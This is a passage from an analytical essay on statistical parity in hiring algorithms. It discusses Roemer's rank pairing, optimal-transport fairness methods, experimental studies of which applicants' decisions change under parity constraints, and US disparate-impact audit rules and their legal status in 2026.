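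But rank pairing also requires everyone in a group to have had roughly the same opportunities, and protected groups are rarely so uniform. Roemer and the labor economist Julian Betts calculated how the United States would have had to divide its school spending in the late 1960s to equalize young men's opportunities to earn good wages. When they defined types by parents' education, they found that the most disadvantaged boys would have received about five times as much per pupil as the most advantaged. Yet the share of Black men in the lowest-paid fifth would have fallen only from 38.1% to 35.3%, because parents' education captured very little of the disadvantage associated with race.

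A racial group contains people with very different parents. If half the applicants in B went to good schools, ranking everyone in B together will favor that half. The employer could divide B further, but then it would have fewer people to rank in each part. If it took every difference in circumstances into account, each applicant might be the only member of a group and so rank first in it.

### What rank measures

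Even among people with the same recorded circumstances, rank reflects more than effort. Roemer acknowledges that his method doesn't distinguish effort from luck, and that it treats the effects of any omitted circumstance as effort. An applicant who was ill on the day of the test, for example, would count as having tried less hard.

Talent is a harder case. In Roemer's Dutch data, about 33% of the lowest-paid fifth of men with the least educated parents had above-average estimated IQs, compared with 69% of the lowest-paid fifth of men with the most educated parents. So people with similar ranks in the two types differed considerably in measured ability. Roemer responds by treating IQ as another circumstance and dividing the types further. Someone who thinks that talent can justify a better position would object. As Khan and colleagues describe it, the philosopher John Rawls held that people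 with the same talents and motivation should have the same opportunities. They note that implementing this through statistical parity assumes that talent and motivation have the same distribution in every group.

Roemer regards the distribution of effort within a type as a circumstance, so he never credits people for a difference between their type and another. He therefore doesn't need to assume that each group tries equally hard in the ordinary sense. Treating the distribution as a circumstance is a moral decision, and no data on the applicants could refute it.

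### Equal ranks and equal decisions

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) compares Rawls's and Roemer's views using an example of four job applicants. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. On the paper's reading of Rawls, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects. On Roemer's view, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because each ranks first within their gender, and Bob may get a worse job than Alice despite having the same education.

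Bob could say that he isn't responsible for the advantages of other men either. The applicant from A who scored 8 and lost out to an applicant from B who scored 6 has the same complaint, and it is stronger if the score measures a skill the job requires from the first day. For example, hospitals should not choose surgeons by their rank among people who had equally poor training. But a training program aims to find people who will learn quickly, and a 6 earned at a bad school may well be better evidence of that than an 8 earned at a good one.

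Roemer's policies mostly avoid this conflict because they act on schooling or income and don't decide who gets a particular job. Khan and colleagues observe that by the time an automated system decides, it is too late to give people the opportunities they missed. Rank pairing is a substitute for providing those opportunities, and part of the burden falls on applicants like the 8 in A.

### Affirmative action with a similarity metric

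Dwork and colleagues start from similarity and reach something close to rank pairing. One remedy they propose when the Lipschitz condition would allow a large parity gap is to adjust the metric. They suggest that if unequal access to resources has left potential undeveloped, one of the strongest members of the disadvantaged group is more like one of the strongest members of the other group than like someone with the same score. Among the metrics that make the earthmover distance between the groups small, they would look for the one closest to the original.

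In the example, adding three points to every score in B reduces that distance to zero and leaves the distances within each group unchanged. The only other adjustment that does both matches the groups in reverse order, pairing A's 13 with B's 1, A's 12 with B's 2, and so on. The requirement to stay close to the original metric rules out the reversed matching, so the adjustment still relies on the original scores to identify who is strong.

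Another of their methods keeps the original metric. It assigns each member of the disadvantaged group a mix of counterparts in the other group, keeping the distances between them short and giving similar people similar mixes. It then chooses a fair rule for the other group and gives each disadvantaged person her counterparts' average chance of selection. The result satisfies parity up to a chosen tolerance, and it satisfies the Lipschitz condition within each group.

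Those two properties alone would not exclude a milder version of G. With scores of 1 to 10 in both groups, a lottery would have both properties if the chance of a job rose steadily with the score in A and fell steadily with it in B. The method guards against this by keeping the distances to the counterparts short. It also blurs ranks somewhat. If neighbors in B are 1/12 apart, their mixes of counterparts must overlap by at least 11/12, whereas a one-to-one pairing would give them no counterparts in common.

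### Equalizing scores while keeping the order within groups

An employer can also apply rank pairing to the scores of a finished model, which researchers call post-processing. Zehlike and colleagues use optimal transport to move every group's scores to the barycenter, the distribution with the lowest average squared transport distance from the groups' distributions, weighted by group size. When each person has a single score, the new score is the weighted average of the groups' scores at that person's rank. A's 13 and B's 10 both become 11.5, and A's 4 and B's 1 both become 2.5. Everyone in A loses 1.5 points and everyone in B gains 1.5.

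Scores keep their order within each group but not across groups. For example, an 8 in B becomes 9.5 and overtakes a 10 in A, which becomes 8.5.

A parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1 allows partial corrections. An applicant with score $s$ receives $s - 1.5\,\theta$ in A and $s + 1.5\,\theta$ in B, which leaves a difference of $3(1-\theta)$ points between the groups. Someone who thinks unequal opportunities explain half of the original difference could choose $\theta = 1/2$.

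The calculation adjusts for any difference between groups, whatever its cause. Zehlike and colleagues warn that if a generally disadvantaged group does unexpectedly well on a test, the procedure will lower its members' scores. They recommend checking how each group performed before choosing $\theta$.

Rosenblatt and Witter's argument for preserving the order within groups is better than their separate claim that parity and counterfactual fairness are equivalent, which was too strong. They argue that a person who outperforms another under the same unfair conditions should also do so in a world without them. They add that stable orderings make an algorithm more transparent and easier to trust.

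Rosenblatt and Witter tested two simple methods on law school data, with four groups defined by race and gender. One measures how many standard deviations a person's prediction is from her group's average and places her at the same point in the whole population's distribution. The other does the same with percentiles. (The printed formula for the percentile method reverses its two steps, but the description is correct.) The prediction errors were 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.881 for a model without any fairness constraint. A counterfactually fair method by Kusner and colleagues had an error of 0.936. It also came close to parity, but it ranked people very differently. Rosenblatt and Witter were surprised that methods meeting the same fairness criteria could disagree so much about individuals. This is much less surprising given that there are many different ways to pair people across groups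 so that both members of each pair get the same result.

They also construct a causal model in which a counterfactually fair predictor does not preserve the order. It favors charming people if they are short and charmless people if they are tall, much as G favors high scorers in A and low scorers in B. The predictor meets the definition of counterfactual fairness only because the definition compares probabilities. Each person is equally likely to be charming or not, so her chance of success is 50% at either height, even though changing her height would always change her actual result.

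The case for preserving the order within a group depends on the unfair conditions having affected everyone in the group equally. Suppose two applicants in B scored 6 and 8, and bad schooling had lowered the first score by five points and the second by one. With equal schooling they would have scored 11 and 9, so preserving their order would preserve some of the unfairness.

### When the correction is compatible with individual fairness

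Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, study the correction that achieves parity with the smallest average squared change in scores. They describe it as treating people similarly when their positions within their own groups are similar, whereas individual fairness is based on their positions in the whole population.

They prove that if the original scores violate parity, this correction can't meet the Lipschitz condition, even if we allow differences in treatment to be a million times the distance between two people. The correction changes an 8 to 6.5 in A and 9.5 in B, but two people with an 8 are at distance zero, so the condition requires treating them the same, however large the multiple. Partial corrections fail too, because they separate the two by $3\theta$ points. Adding random noise with mean zero doesn't remove the difference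 between their average scores.

The theorem assumes that the correction applies to every possible score in both groups, including scores that nobody in a group has. If every applicant in A had scored higher than every applicant in B, no applicant in A would have the same score as one in B, and a lenient enough condition could hold for the actual applicants.

A looser requirement is often compatible with the correction. It says that people whose original scores differ by less than $\epsilon$ must receive new scores that differ by less than $\delta$. If the correction changes no score by more than $L$, two such people end up less than $L + \epsilon + L$ apart. The requirement therefore holds whenever

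$$2L \le \delta - \epsilon.$$

In the example, $L$ is 1.5, so the full correction is acceptable if $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 4$. If $\delta$ is only 3, the employer can safely make two thirds of the correction, which leaves a difference of one point between the groups. The theorem reduces the conflict of principles to how many points of unequal treatment are tolerable, which people still have to decide.

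Xu and Strohmer also argue that optimizing accuracy largely answers the objection that parity permits careless or malicious selection. Their argument holds for an employer who has good scores and ignores them, since the best correction keeps the order within each group. But "accuracy" here means closeness to the model's original scores. If the employer couldn't read the applications from B and scored them at random, the correction would preserve that random order.

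### Reasons for parity that do not depend on pairs

Some arguments for statistical parity do not require deciding who should be paired with whom. One is that records of past outcomes may be biased. If managers have underrated employees from B for years, a criterion that uses their performance reviews, such as equalized odds, will inherit the bias. Parity ignores the reviews, but it would also ignore accurate ones. Heidari and colleagues show that parity fits their version of Rawls's principle if everyone equally deserves the favorable decision. That assumption is strong in hiring but more natural in cases such as access to a basic service.

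Parity also avoids the dispute over a similarity metric. Zehlike and colleagues doubt that anyone could construct a metric that is both less biased than the scores already in use and practical for thousands of applicants. Checking parity requires only the decisions and the group memberships. Rank pairing also requires a credible order within each group, but it doesn't require comparing scores across groups.

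Finally, the groups' shares may matter in themselves. Khan and colleagues point out that winning one contest brings training and experience that help people win the next, so a group that gets few jobs today may have fewer qualified applicants later. Roemer's goal in *How to Equalize Opportunities* (2009) is to make the distribution of outcomes as equal as possible across types, while inequality remains within each type. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) similarly argues that if opportunities were truly equal, parity should hold, possibly after taking legitimate differences into account. This argument relies partly on the disputed equivalence between parity and counterfactual fairness, but the conclusion is plausible without it if the groups have similar talents and aims. Still, equal selection rates would not by themselves make up for the schooling people missed.

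These are good reasons to want parity between groups, and classifier G provides it without relying on biased performance reviews or a metric. But under G, all ten rank pairs are discordant. Worse schools could justify treating B's best applicant like A's best, but not rejecting her in favor of the worst applicant in her own group.

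## How trained models reach parity, and through whom

When developers add a parity requirement to a model, they specify the selection rates but not whose decisions should change to produce them. The trained model could resemble F, which gives people with equal scores the same decision, or G, which gives them opposite decisions. In experiments since 2017, models trained on real data have been much less extreme than G, but some have departed from F in similar ways.

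### Models that cannot use gender

Many early methods used gender or race during training but withheld it from the finished model, because using it to make decisions might be illegal. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) showed that such a model can instead use a trait that correlates with gender, such as hair length. They simulated 2,000 job candidates from a company that had always hired on work experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women averaged 5, so an ordinary model trained on the company's records hired far more men. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring.

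With a parity constraint, the model hired women at about 1.05 times the men's rate by favoring long hair. Several women with 12 or more years of experience lost jobs because their hair was short, while some less experienced men with long hair gained them. Like the applicant in group B who scored 10 under G, those women could complain without comparing themselves to the other group.

The effect was milder in real data. Lipton and colleagues took about 9,000 applications to a US master's program in computer science, where men and women had almost equal admission rates, and introduced bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other characteristics, such as country and research interests, predicted gender only slightly better than chance. Even so, when the researchers added the parity constraint, 43 people in the test half of the data lost their places, including five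 women whose records resembled men's.

This model was also far from parity. Its impact ratio rose only from 0.71 to 0.78, the most the method could achieve on these data. Separate cut-offs for men and women brought the ratio to nearly 1 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They also preserve the ranking within each gender and can be set without any woman losing a place.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, a 2020 paper, uses academic fields to illustrate the problem. Historically, more women have chosen human-computer interaction than machine learning, so a model can reach parity by favoring applicants in human-computer interaction. This disadvantages women in machine learning, although the correction was supposed to help women.

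Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved that a better algorithm would not remove this behavior. They studied predictions of a numerical outcome, such as salary, for two groups when the model can't use group membership. Under mild assumptions, the most accurate predictor that satisfies parity depends on both a person's expected outcome and how strongly her characteristics point to one group or the other. In general, it does not rank people by their expected outcomes.

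### Parity on two attributes separately

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical population divided evenly by race and gender, and a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. The classifier accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but no Black women or white men.

If we treat race as the group and gender as the only other characteristic, this is classifier G again. The only way to pair Black and white people so that both people in every pair get the same decision is to match Black men with white women and Black women with white men. If we pair people of the same gender instead, the two people in every pair get different decisions.

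The example is invented, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. They used data on 1,994 US communities rather than individuals, and compared false positive rates (how often the model wrongly predicted high crime) rather than selection rates. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, provides more direct evidence. Citing experiments from 2019, it reports that common fairness methods frequently meet their targets for single attributes but leave substantial gaps for combinations of them.

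Requiring parity for every possible subgroup cannot fix this, because the people a classifier rejects are themselves a subgroup, with a selection rate of zero. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups defined from protected attributes by a rule of limited complexity. They prove that finding the worst-treated of these subgroups can still be computationally intractable, although ordinary learning algorithms often find it in practice.

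### Whose decisions change

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, applied several parity methods to five datasets and recorded which people received a different decision than they did from an ordinary model. On every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people whose decision changed under at least one method had it change under all of them.

The methods also reached parity at very different selection rates. The table shows three of the methods on Adult, a dataset of US census records in which the favorable decision is a prediction that someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

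| Model | Men selected | Women selected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No parity requirement | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Removes gender information from the data before training | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| Penalizes the model if a second model can infer gender from its output | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Changes uncertain decisions after training | 9.3% | 8.8% |

The last three models all have parity gaps below one percentage point. But the first of the three selects about twice as many women as the third, which closes the gap solely by rejecting men.

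For one method, more than 37% of the changed decisions on the Adult dataset widened the gap, either by rejecting a woman or by accepting a man. Krco and colleagues suggest that some of these changes may have helped to preserve accuracy.

They also found that most methods mainly changed the decisions the original model had been least certain about. This is some evidence that the methods do not resemble G, which rejects the strongest applicants in group B. It also makes the small overlap less surprising, because there may be many borderline cases and little reason to choose one over another.

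Retraining a model with the same method can change who benefits. On the Adult dataset, one method changed an average of 18.9% of decisions, but only 0.06% changed in all ten training runs. This is partly because the method is designed to choose randomly among several classifiers. The method that adjusts uncertain decisions after training involves no randomness, so it changed the same decisions every time.

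Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, studied this instability using equalized odds instead of parity. They trained ten models to predict high-school students' performance, varying only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Before any fairness correction, the models' predictions mostly agreed. After a correction, the predictions still agreed for roughly half of the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin flip.

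Adding a fairness requirement can increase the number of acceptable models, and with it the disagreement between them. Long and colleagues explain how this can happen with a single cut-off. Without the requirement, one cut-off is the most accurate. The requirement rules it out and leaves two others that are equally accurate and equally fair. Anyone whose score lies between those two is accepted or rejected depending on which one the developer uses.

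Variation across seeds isn't enough to determine how often partners' decisions differ, because that also depends, as with lotteries, on whether their decisions vary together. The variation is also avoidable. In the student data, averaging the scores of 17 corrected models reduced it to its original level.

### Training with a pairing fixed in advance

Kim and colleagues try to control how a model reaches parity by choosing a pairing before they train it. If $\ell$ measures the error of a prediction and $T$ assigns each member of A a partner in B, their method minimizes

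$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i,s_i)\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big|f(x_j,A) - f(T(x_j),B)\big|.$$

The first term is the average error over $n$ people with characteristics $x_i$, group $s_i$ and true outcome $y_i$. The second is matched demographic parity, the average difference between partners' scores over $m$ pairs. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on giving partners similar scores and less on accuracy.

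Even a bad pairing would bring the groups' average scores together, so an employer who matched A's best applicants with B's worst would train something like G. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues recommend the pairing with the lowest transport cost, based on people's characteristics. They repeatedly draw equally large random samples from the two groups and find the lowest-cost pairing between them each time. A person's partner can change from one draw to the next, so only the rule for choosing partners is fixed in advance.

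Their Theorem 4.2 gives a reason to prefer close partners. Consider a subset $C$ of people, such as those over 60. The theorem states that the difference between the two groups' average scores within $C$ is at most

$$L\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|X - T(X)\|^2} \;+\; \mathrm{TV}_C \;+\; U\delta.$$

Here $L$ limits how quickly the score can change as a person's characteristics change, and the square root measures how far apart partners are. $\mathrm{TV}_C$ is the total variation distance between the two groups' characteristics within $C$, $\delta$ is the average difference between partners' scores, and $U$ is a constant that depends on the subset and the two groups. The pairing $T$ in the theorem brings partners' scores as close together as possible, so it may differ from the pairing used in training.

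The idea is that close partners usually belong to the same subsets, so a model that treats partners alike will also treat the groups alike within most subsets. But the printed bound is too strong for small subsets. Suppose the only characteristic, $x$, is close to 0.5 for 98% of each group, close to 0 for 1% and close to 1 for the last 1%. The model scores members of A as $x$ and members of B as $1-x$, so $L = 1$.

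Matching each $x$ with $1-x$ gives partners equal scores, so $\delta = 0$. Only the 2% of people at the extremes have distant partners, so the average squared distance is about 0.02 and its square root is about 0.14. Let $C$ contain the people with $x$ close to 1. The groups have the same characteristics within $C$, so by the theorem their average scores there should differ by at most about 0.14. But members of A in $C$ score close to 1 and members of B close to 0.

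The error comes from averaging the distance over everyone, when the partners of people in $C$ may be unusually far away. We can correct it by dividing the average squared distance by the subset's share of the group. In the example this gives $0.02/0.01 = 2$. Its square root, about 1.41, is a valid limit but too large to be useful. Closer partners still strengthen the guarantee, but it weakens as the subset gets smaller.

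### Gaps within subsets

Kim and colleagues tested the method on Adult and three other public datasets, German (credit), Dutch (occupations) and Bank (bank deposits). They compared it with three established parity methods, repeating each comparison on five random splits of the data into training and test sets. Reduction solves a series of ordinary classification problems, Reg penalizes the gap in average scores, and Adv penalizes a model if a second model can predict group membership from its scores.

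For the Dutch census data, every method was set to an average-score gap of 0.120 between men and women, and the gaps were then measured among married and unmarried people.

| Gap between men and women | Reduction | Reg | Adv | Kim and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rates, married | 0.258 | 0.372 | 0.237 | 0.204 |
| Average scores, married | 0.182 | 0.164 | 0.187 | 0.152 |
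| Selection rates, unmarried | 0.061 | 0.131 | 0.095 | 0.068 |
| Average scores, unmarried | 0.045 | 0.062 | 0.098 | 0.036 |

Their method has the smallest gap in every row except the third. Its lead is largest for selection rates among married people, but that comparison isn't entirely even, because the methods had equal overall gaps in average scores but not necessarily in selection rates. Among married people, its gap in average scores is only 0.012 smaller than the next best method's. All four methods leave much larger gaps among married people than unmarried people, so a closer pairing reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

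Krco and colleagues found a similar problem on the Adult dataset. Nearly all of the models were close to parity overall but had an impact ratio below 0.5 among people under 26. At a ratio of 0.5, a third of the young people selected would have a rejected partner even in the most favorable pairing. The gap in percentage points could still be small if the models select few young people.

Kim and colleagues report that the new method was usually not much less accurate than the most accurate rival, and that it did best on the German dataset. They also tried a version of the pairing that prioritized matching people with the same true outcome. On the Adult dataset, at a parity gap of 0.033, this raised accuracy from 80.6% to 81.0% and slightly reduced violations of equalized odds, but it made the paired people less alike in other characteristics.

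### Changing only the recorded group

Kim and colleagues change a person's recorded group, leave everything else the same and check whether the prediction changes. They call the share of unchanged predictions "consistency". This test gives the most direct comparison with F, which would score 1, and G, which would score 0.

| Dataset | Parity gap | Reduction | Reg | Adv | Kim and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
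| Adult | 0.08 | 0.915 | 0.902 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| German | 0.06 | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.965 |
| Dutch | 0.17 | 0.952 | 0.914 | 0.921 | 0.980 |
| Bank | 0.04 | 0.927 | 0.978 | 0.911 | 0.972 |

By this measure, all the models are much closer to F than to G, since changing the recorded group affects 2% to 10% of people. Kim and colleagues describe their method as consistently the best and print its figure in bold for all four datasets, but Reg scored higher on Bank, at 0.978 against 0.972.

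None of these models satisfies parity exactly, and those trained on the Dutch data are far from it. With a parity gap of 0.17, any pairing of actual men and women must include at least 17% of pairs in which one person is selected and the other is not. The new method's consistency of 0.980 is compatible with this because the test pairs each person with a hypothetical copy of themselves who may not resemble anyone in the other group.

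High consistency also doesn't rule out a reversal through other characteristics. Any model that never uses gender scores 1, including the one that hired on hair length. The employer who reproduces G by hiring every finance graduate also scores 1.

### Small shifts for everyone or exact parity for some

A developer who wants to reduce a gap without eliminating it must choose how to penalize what remains. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice affects who benefits. The paper studies numerical predictions rather than yes/no decisions, and looks for new scores that stay close to the original ones while reducing the difference between two groups.

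One penalty is the squared Wasserstein distance, which grows with the square of the differences between partners' scores. The other is the total variation distance, which measures how many people lack a partner with exactly the same score, regardless of how large the differences are.

Suppose the groups are the same size, the model can use group membership, and three pairs of people have scores that differ by 1, 2 and 6 points. We set the strength of the first penalty so that it halves every difference, and the strength of the second so that giving both people in a pair the same score is worthwhile only if their scores started less than four points apart.

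| Original scores in A and B | Squared Wasserstein penalty | Total variation penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 9 | 9.75 and 9.25 | 9.5 and 9.5 |
| 20 and 18 | 19.5 and 18.5 | 19 and 19 |
| 36 and 30 | 34.5 and 31.5 | 36 and 30 |

The squared Wasserstein penalty shifts everyone's score a little, but the partners in each pair still have different scores, so some cut-off would separate them. With the total variation penalty, two of the three pairs receive matching decisions at every cut-off, but the third pair's gap is not reduced. Reducing a gap without closing it would make the predictions less accurate and leave this penalty unchanged.

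Generali Lince and colleagues call the first approach egalitarian and the second sufficientarian, because the second aims for enough equality for most people. That label seems generous, since the approach leaves out the people with the largest differences. On real data, the squared Wasserstein penalty usually gave better results, even when they measured the remaining unfairness by total variation distance.

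When the model can't use group membership, their formula for the squared Wasserstein penalty also helps explain the hair-length example. Within each pair, the person whose characteristics point more strongly to one group receives the larger adjustment. A long-haired man is therefore adjusted much the same way as a long-haired woman, and a short-haired woman may be adjusted in the wrong direction.

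### How common these patterns are

On this evidence, a complete reversal like G seems unlikely in models trained on informative data about both groups. Milder problems, such as gaps within subsets and decisions that depend on the choice of method, appear repeatedly. The experiments tested common methods on only a few public datasets, so we can't infer from them what share of the systems in use have these problems.

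Some of the datasets are also very small. German contains 1,000 loan applicants, so each of Kim and colleagues' test sets had 200 people, or about 100 in each half when split by age. If a third of those 100 are women, changing the decision for one woman changes the women's selection rate by three percentage points. In the younger half, the gap was 0.077 for the new method and 0.118 for Reduction. That difference amounts to one or two decisions per test set. Averaging over five test sets helps, but they all come from the same 1,000 people.

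All the experimental papers discussed here except the one by Kearns and colleagues use the Adult dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across five unrelated datasets would be. Adult also records earnings rather than hiring decisions, so researchers can use it to see whose predictions a parity method changes, but not how carefully an employer would read each group's applications.

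## What an audit of selection rates can show

Researchers who study parity methods can inspect a model, vary one input and see how the output changes. An auditor of a real hiring system often knows only how many people in each group applied and how many the employer selected.

### The four-fifths guideline

The best-known US rule for such audits comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four federal agencies adopted these in 1978 to explain how they would apply Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially worse result for one race, sex or ethnic group.

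This is a rule of thumb for enforcement. Smaller differences can still count if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if few people applied.

Suppose an employer selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.8, which meets the guideline. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size with 100 applicants in each group, but almost certainly not with 1,000. An agency might therefore investigate the larger case even though its ratio meets the guideline.

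Under the limits derived earlier, these rates allow anywhere from 10% to 90% of pairs to be discordant. At the lower end, each of the 40 people selected from B has a selected partner in A. At the upper end, all 90 people selected have a partner whom the employer rejected. If the employer had selected 39% of B, it would have failed the guideline, but the range would have barely changed, to 11% to 89%. Selecting 50% of B would raise the ratio to 1 but widen the range.

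The guidelines also contain a "bottom line" provision, under which the agencies will not usually examine the separate steps of a selection process if the whole process has no adverse impact. There are exceptions, such as height and weight requirements that courts have found irrelevant to similar jobs (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010).

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of selection rates for some hiring software. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has undergone a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

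The city's implementing rule requires an independent auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal disparities that don't appear in the separate ratios. A classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, like the one Kearns and colleagues imagined, has a ratio of 1 for sex and for race, but a ratio of 0 for Black women.

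For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the whole sample's median. This comparison can miss large differences. A hiring tool with the scores from the earlier lender example would have an impact ratio of 1, because half of each group is above the overall median, even though a higher cut-off could exclude everyone in B.

The rule also lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. If one employer selects 60% of A and 40% of B, and another of the same size selects 40% of A and 60% of B, the combined ratio is 1, although each employer alone has a ratio of 0.67.

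Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the published figure could lead to a lawsuit under other laws. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the law's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

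### The legal position in late 2026

The four-fifths guideline belongs to disparate-impact law, which covers practices that seem neutral but disadvantage one group, whether or not the employer intended this. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* explains that the Supreme Court recognized such claims in 1971 and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991.

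At trial, the claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. According to the Justice Department, an executive order that year rejected disparate-impact liability where it creates a nearly insurmountable presumption that unequal outcomes are discriminatory. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then planned to close almost all pending charges based solely on disparate impact by September 30, 2025. Paretti notes in *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*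 that the people who filed those charges could still sue on their own.

In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the EEOC that its guidelines were unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the guidelines pressure employers to make decisions based on race to avoid liability. The opinion would limit liability to practices whose effects strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and would presume that aptitude tests and similar requirements are related to the job. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders responded that the Supreme Court has long treated the two parts of Title VII as compatible, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

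The opinion does not bind courts or private litigants. It also does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). The guidelines were still in effect when the Justice Department issued the opinion. The EEOC has since moved to rescind its own version, and its published agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The National Law Review quotes the EEOC as saying that rescission would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

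But other agencies are retreating too. The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its regulations effective July 31, 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports a similar step for schools.

Some states are moving the other way. In Illinois, amendments that took effect on January 1, 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer in late 2026 therefore has little reason to fear a federal disparate-impact case but can still face a private or state one. This makes it harder to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers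 on Hiring Tests* (2026) attributes that difficulty to the June opinion.

### What a gap proves and what parity proves

Selection rates are much better evidence against a claim of identical treatment than for one. If the rates differ, no pairing of the whole groups can give the same decision to both people in every pair, so an auditor can reject the claim without deciding whether to match people by test score, rank or a causal model. Equal rates show only that some pairing can do this, and it may be one that nobody would defend, as with G.

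A gap in selection rates doesn't by itself prove unfair treatment. Suppose a delivery company hires every applicant with a driving license and nobody else, and 60% of the applicants from A have one, compared with 40% of those from B. The gap is 20 points, yet any two applicants with the same license status receive the same decision. Discordant pairs are unavoidable because any pairing of the whole groups must match at least 20% of A's applicants, all license holders, with applicants from B who have no license.

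A gap in selection rates is still a reason to ask why fewer people in B have licenses and whether the job really requires one, but one cannot answer those questions from the rates.

An auditor also has to decide whose rates to compare. In *Wards Cove*, a 1989 case, workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most workers in other jobs were white. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough and required them to identify the specific practices that caused the disparity. People in one kind of job are not necessarily applicants for another, so comparing the two workforces may not show how the employer treated applicants.

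### Pairings chosen after the decisions

The problem is worse when the party under audit supplies the pairing. If that party already knows the decisions, it can choose a pairing that makes them look counterfactually fair. De Lara and colleagues warn about this fair-washing and therefore require anyone who relies on a pairing to justify it (section 6.3).

It is hard to say what would count as a justification. One natural requirement is that the matched individuals be realistic. De Lara and colleagues object to counterfactuals that change a man's recorded gender and nothing else, because the result might be a woman who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg. Couplings avoid this problem by drawing every partner from the actual members of the other group. The agreeing pairing for G therefore meets the requirement too, even though it matches an applicant from A who has a 10 with an applicant from B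 who has a 5. Both applicants are realistic, but that doesn't give us a reason to compare them.

An auditor could also check whether the pairing still works on next year's applicants. This would expose a company that had matched accepted people with accepted people by name, but not one that wrote down the rule "match scores of 6 to 10 in A with scores five points lower in B, and scores of 1 to 5 in A with scores five points higher". As long as the company keeps using G, partners under this rule will keep receiving the same decision.

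A justification for the pairing therefore has to explain, without mentioning the decisions, why the partners are alike in ways that matter for the job. Fixing the pairing in advance helps, but a company that knows how its model behaves could still choose a pairing that favors it. A company that knows which figures an auditor will examine can also influence those figures, so a good result deserves less trust than a bad one.

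### Connecticut v. Teal

The Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Four Black employees of a state welfare agency were working provisionally as supervisors. To keep the position permanently, they first had to pass a written test, and all four failed. The state then chose among those who had passed, considering their past performance, supervisors' recommendations and seniority.

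| | Black candidates | White candidates | Lower rate divided by higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, out of those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 0.40 |
| Promoted, out of all who took the test | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 0.59 |

The test failed the four-fifths guideline, but Black candidates did better than white candidates in the final result. The state argued that this result was a complete defense.

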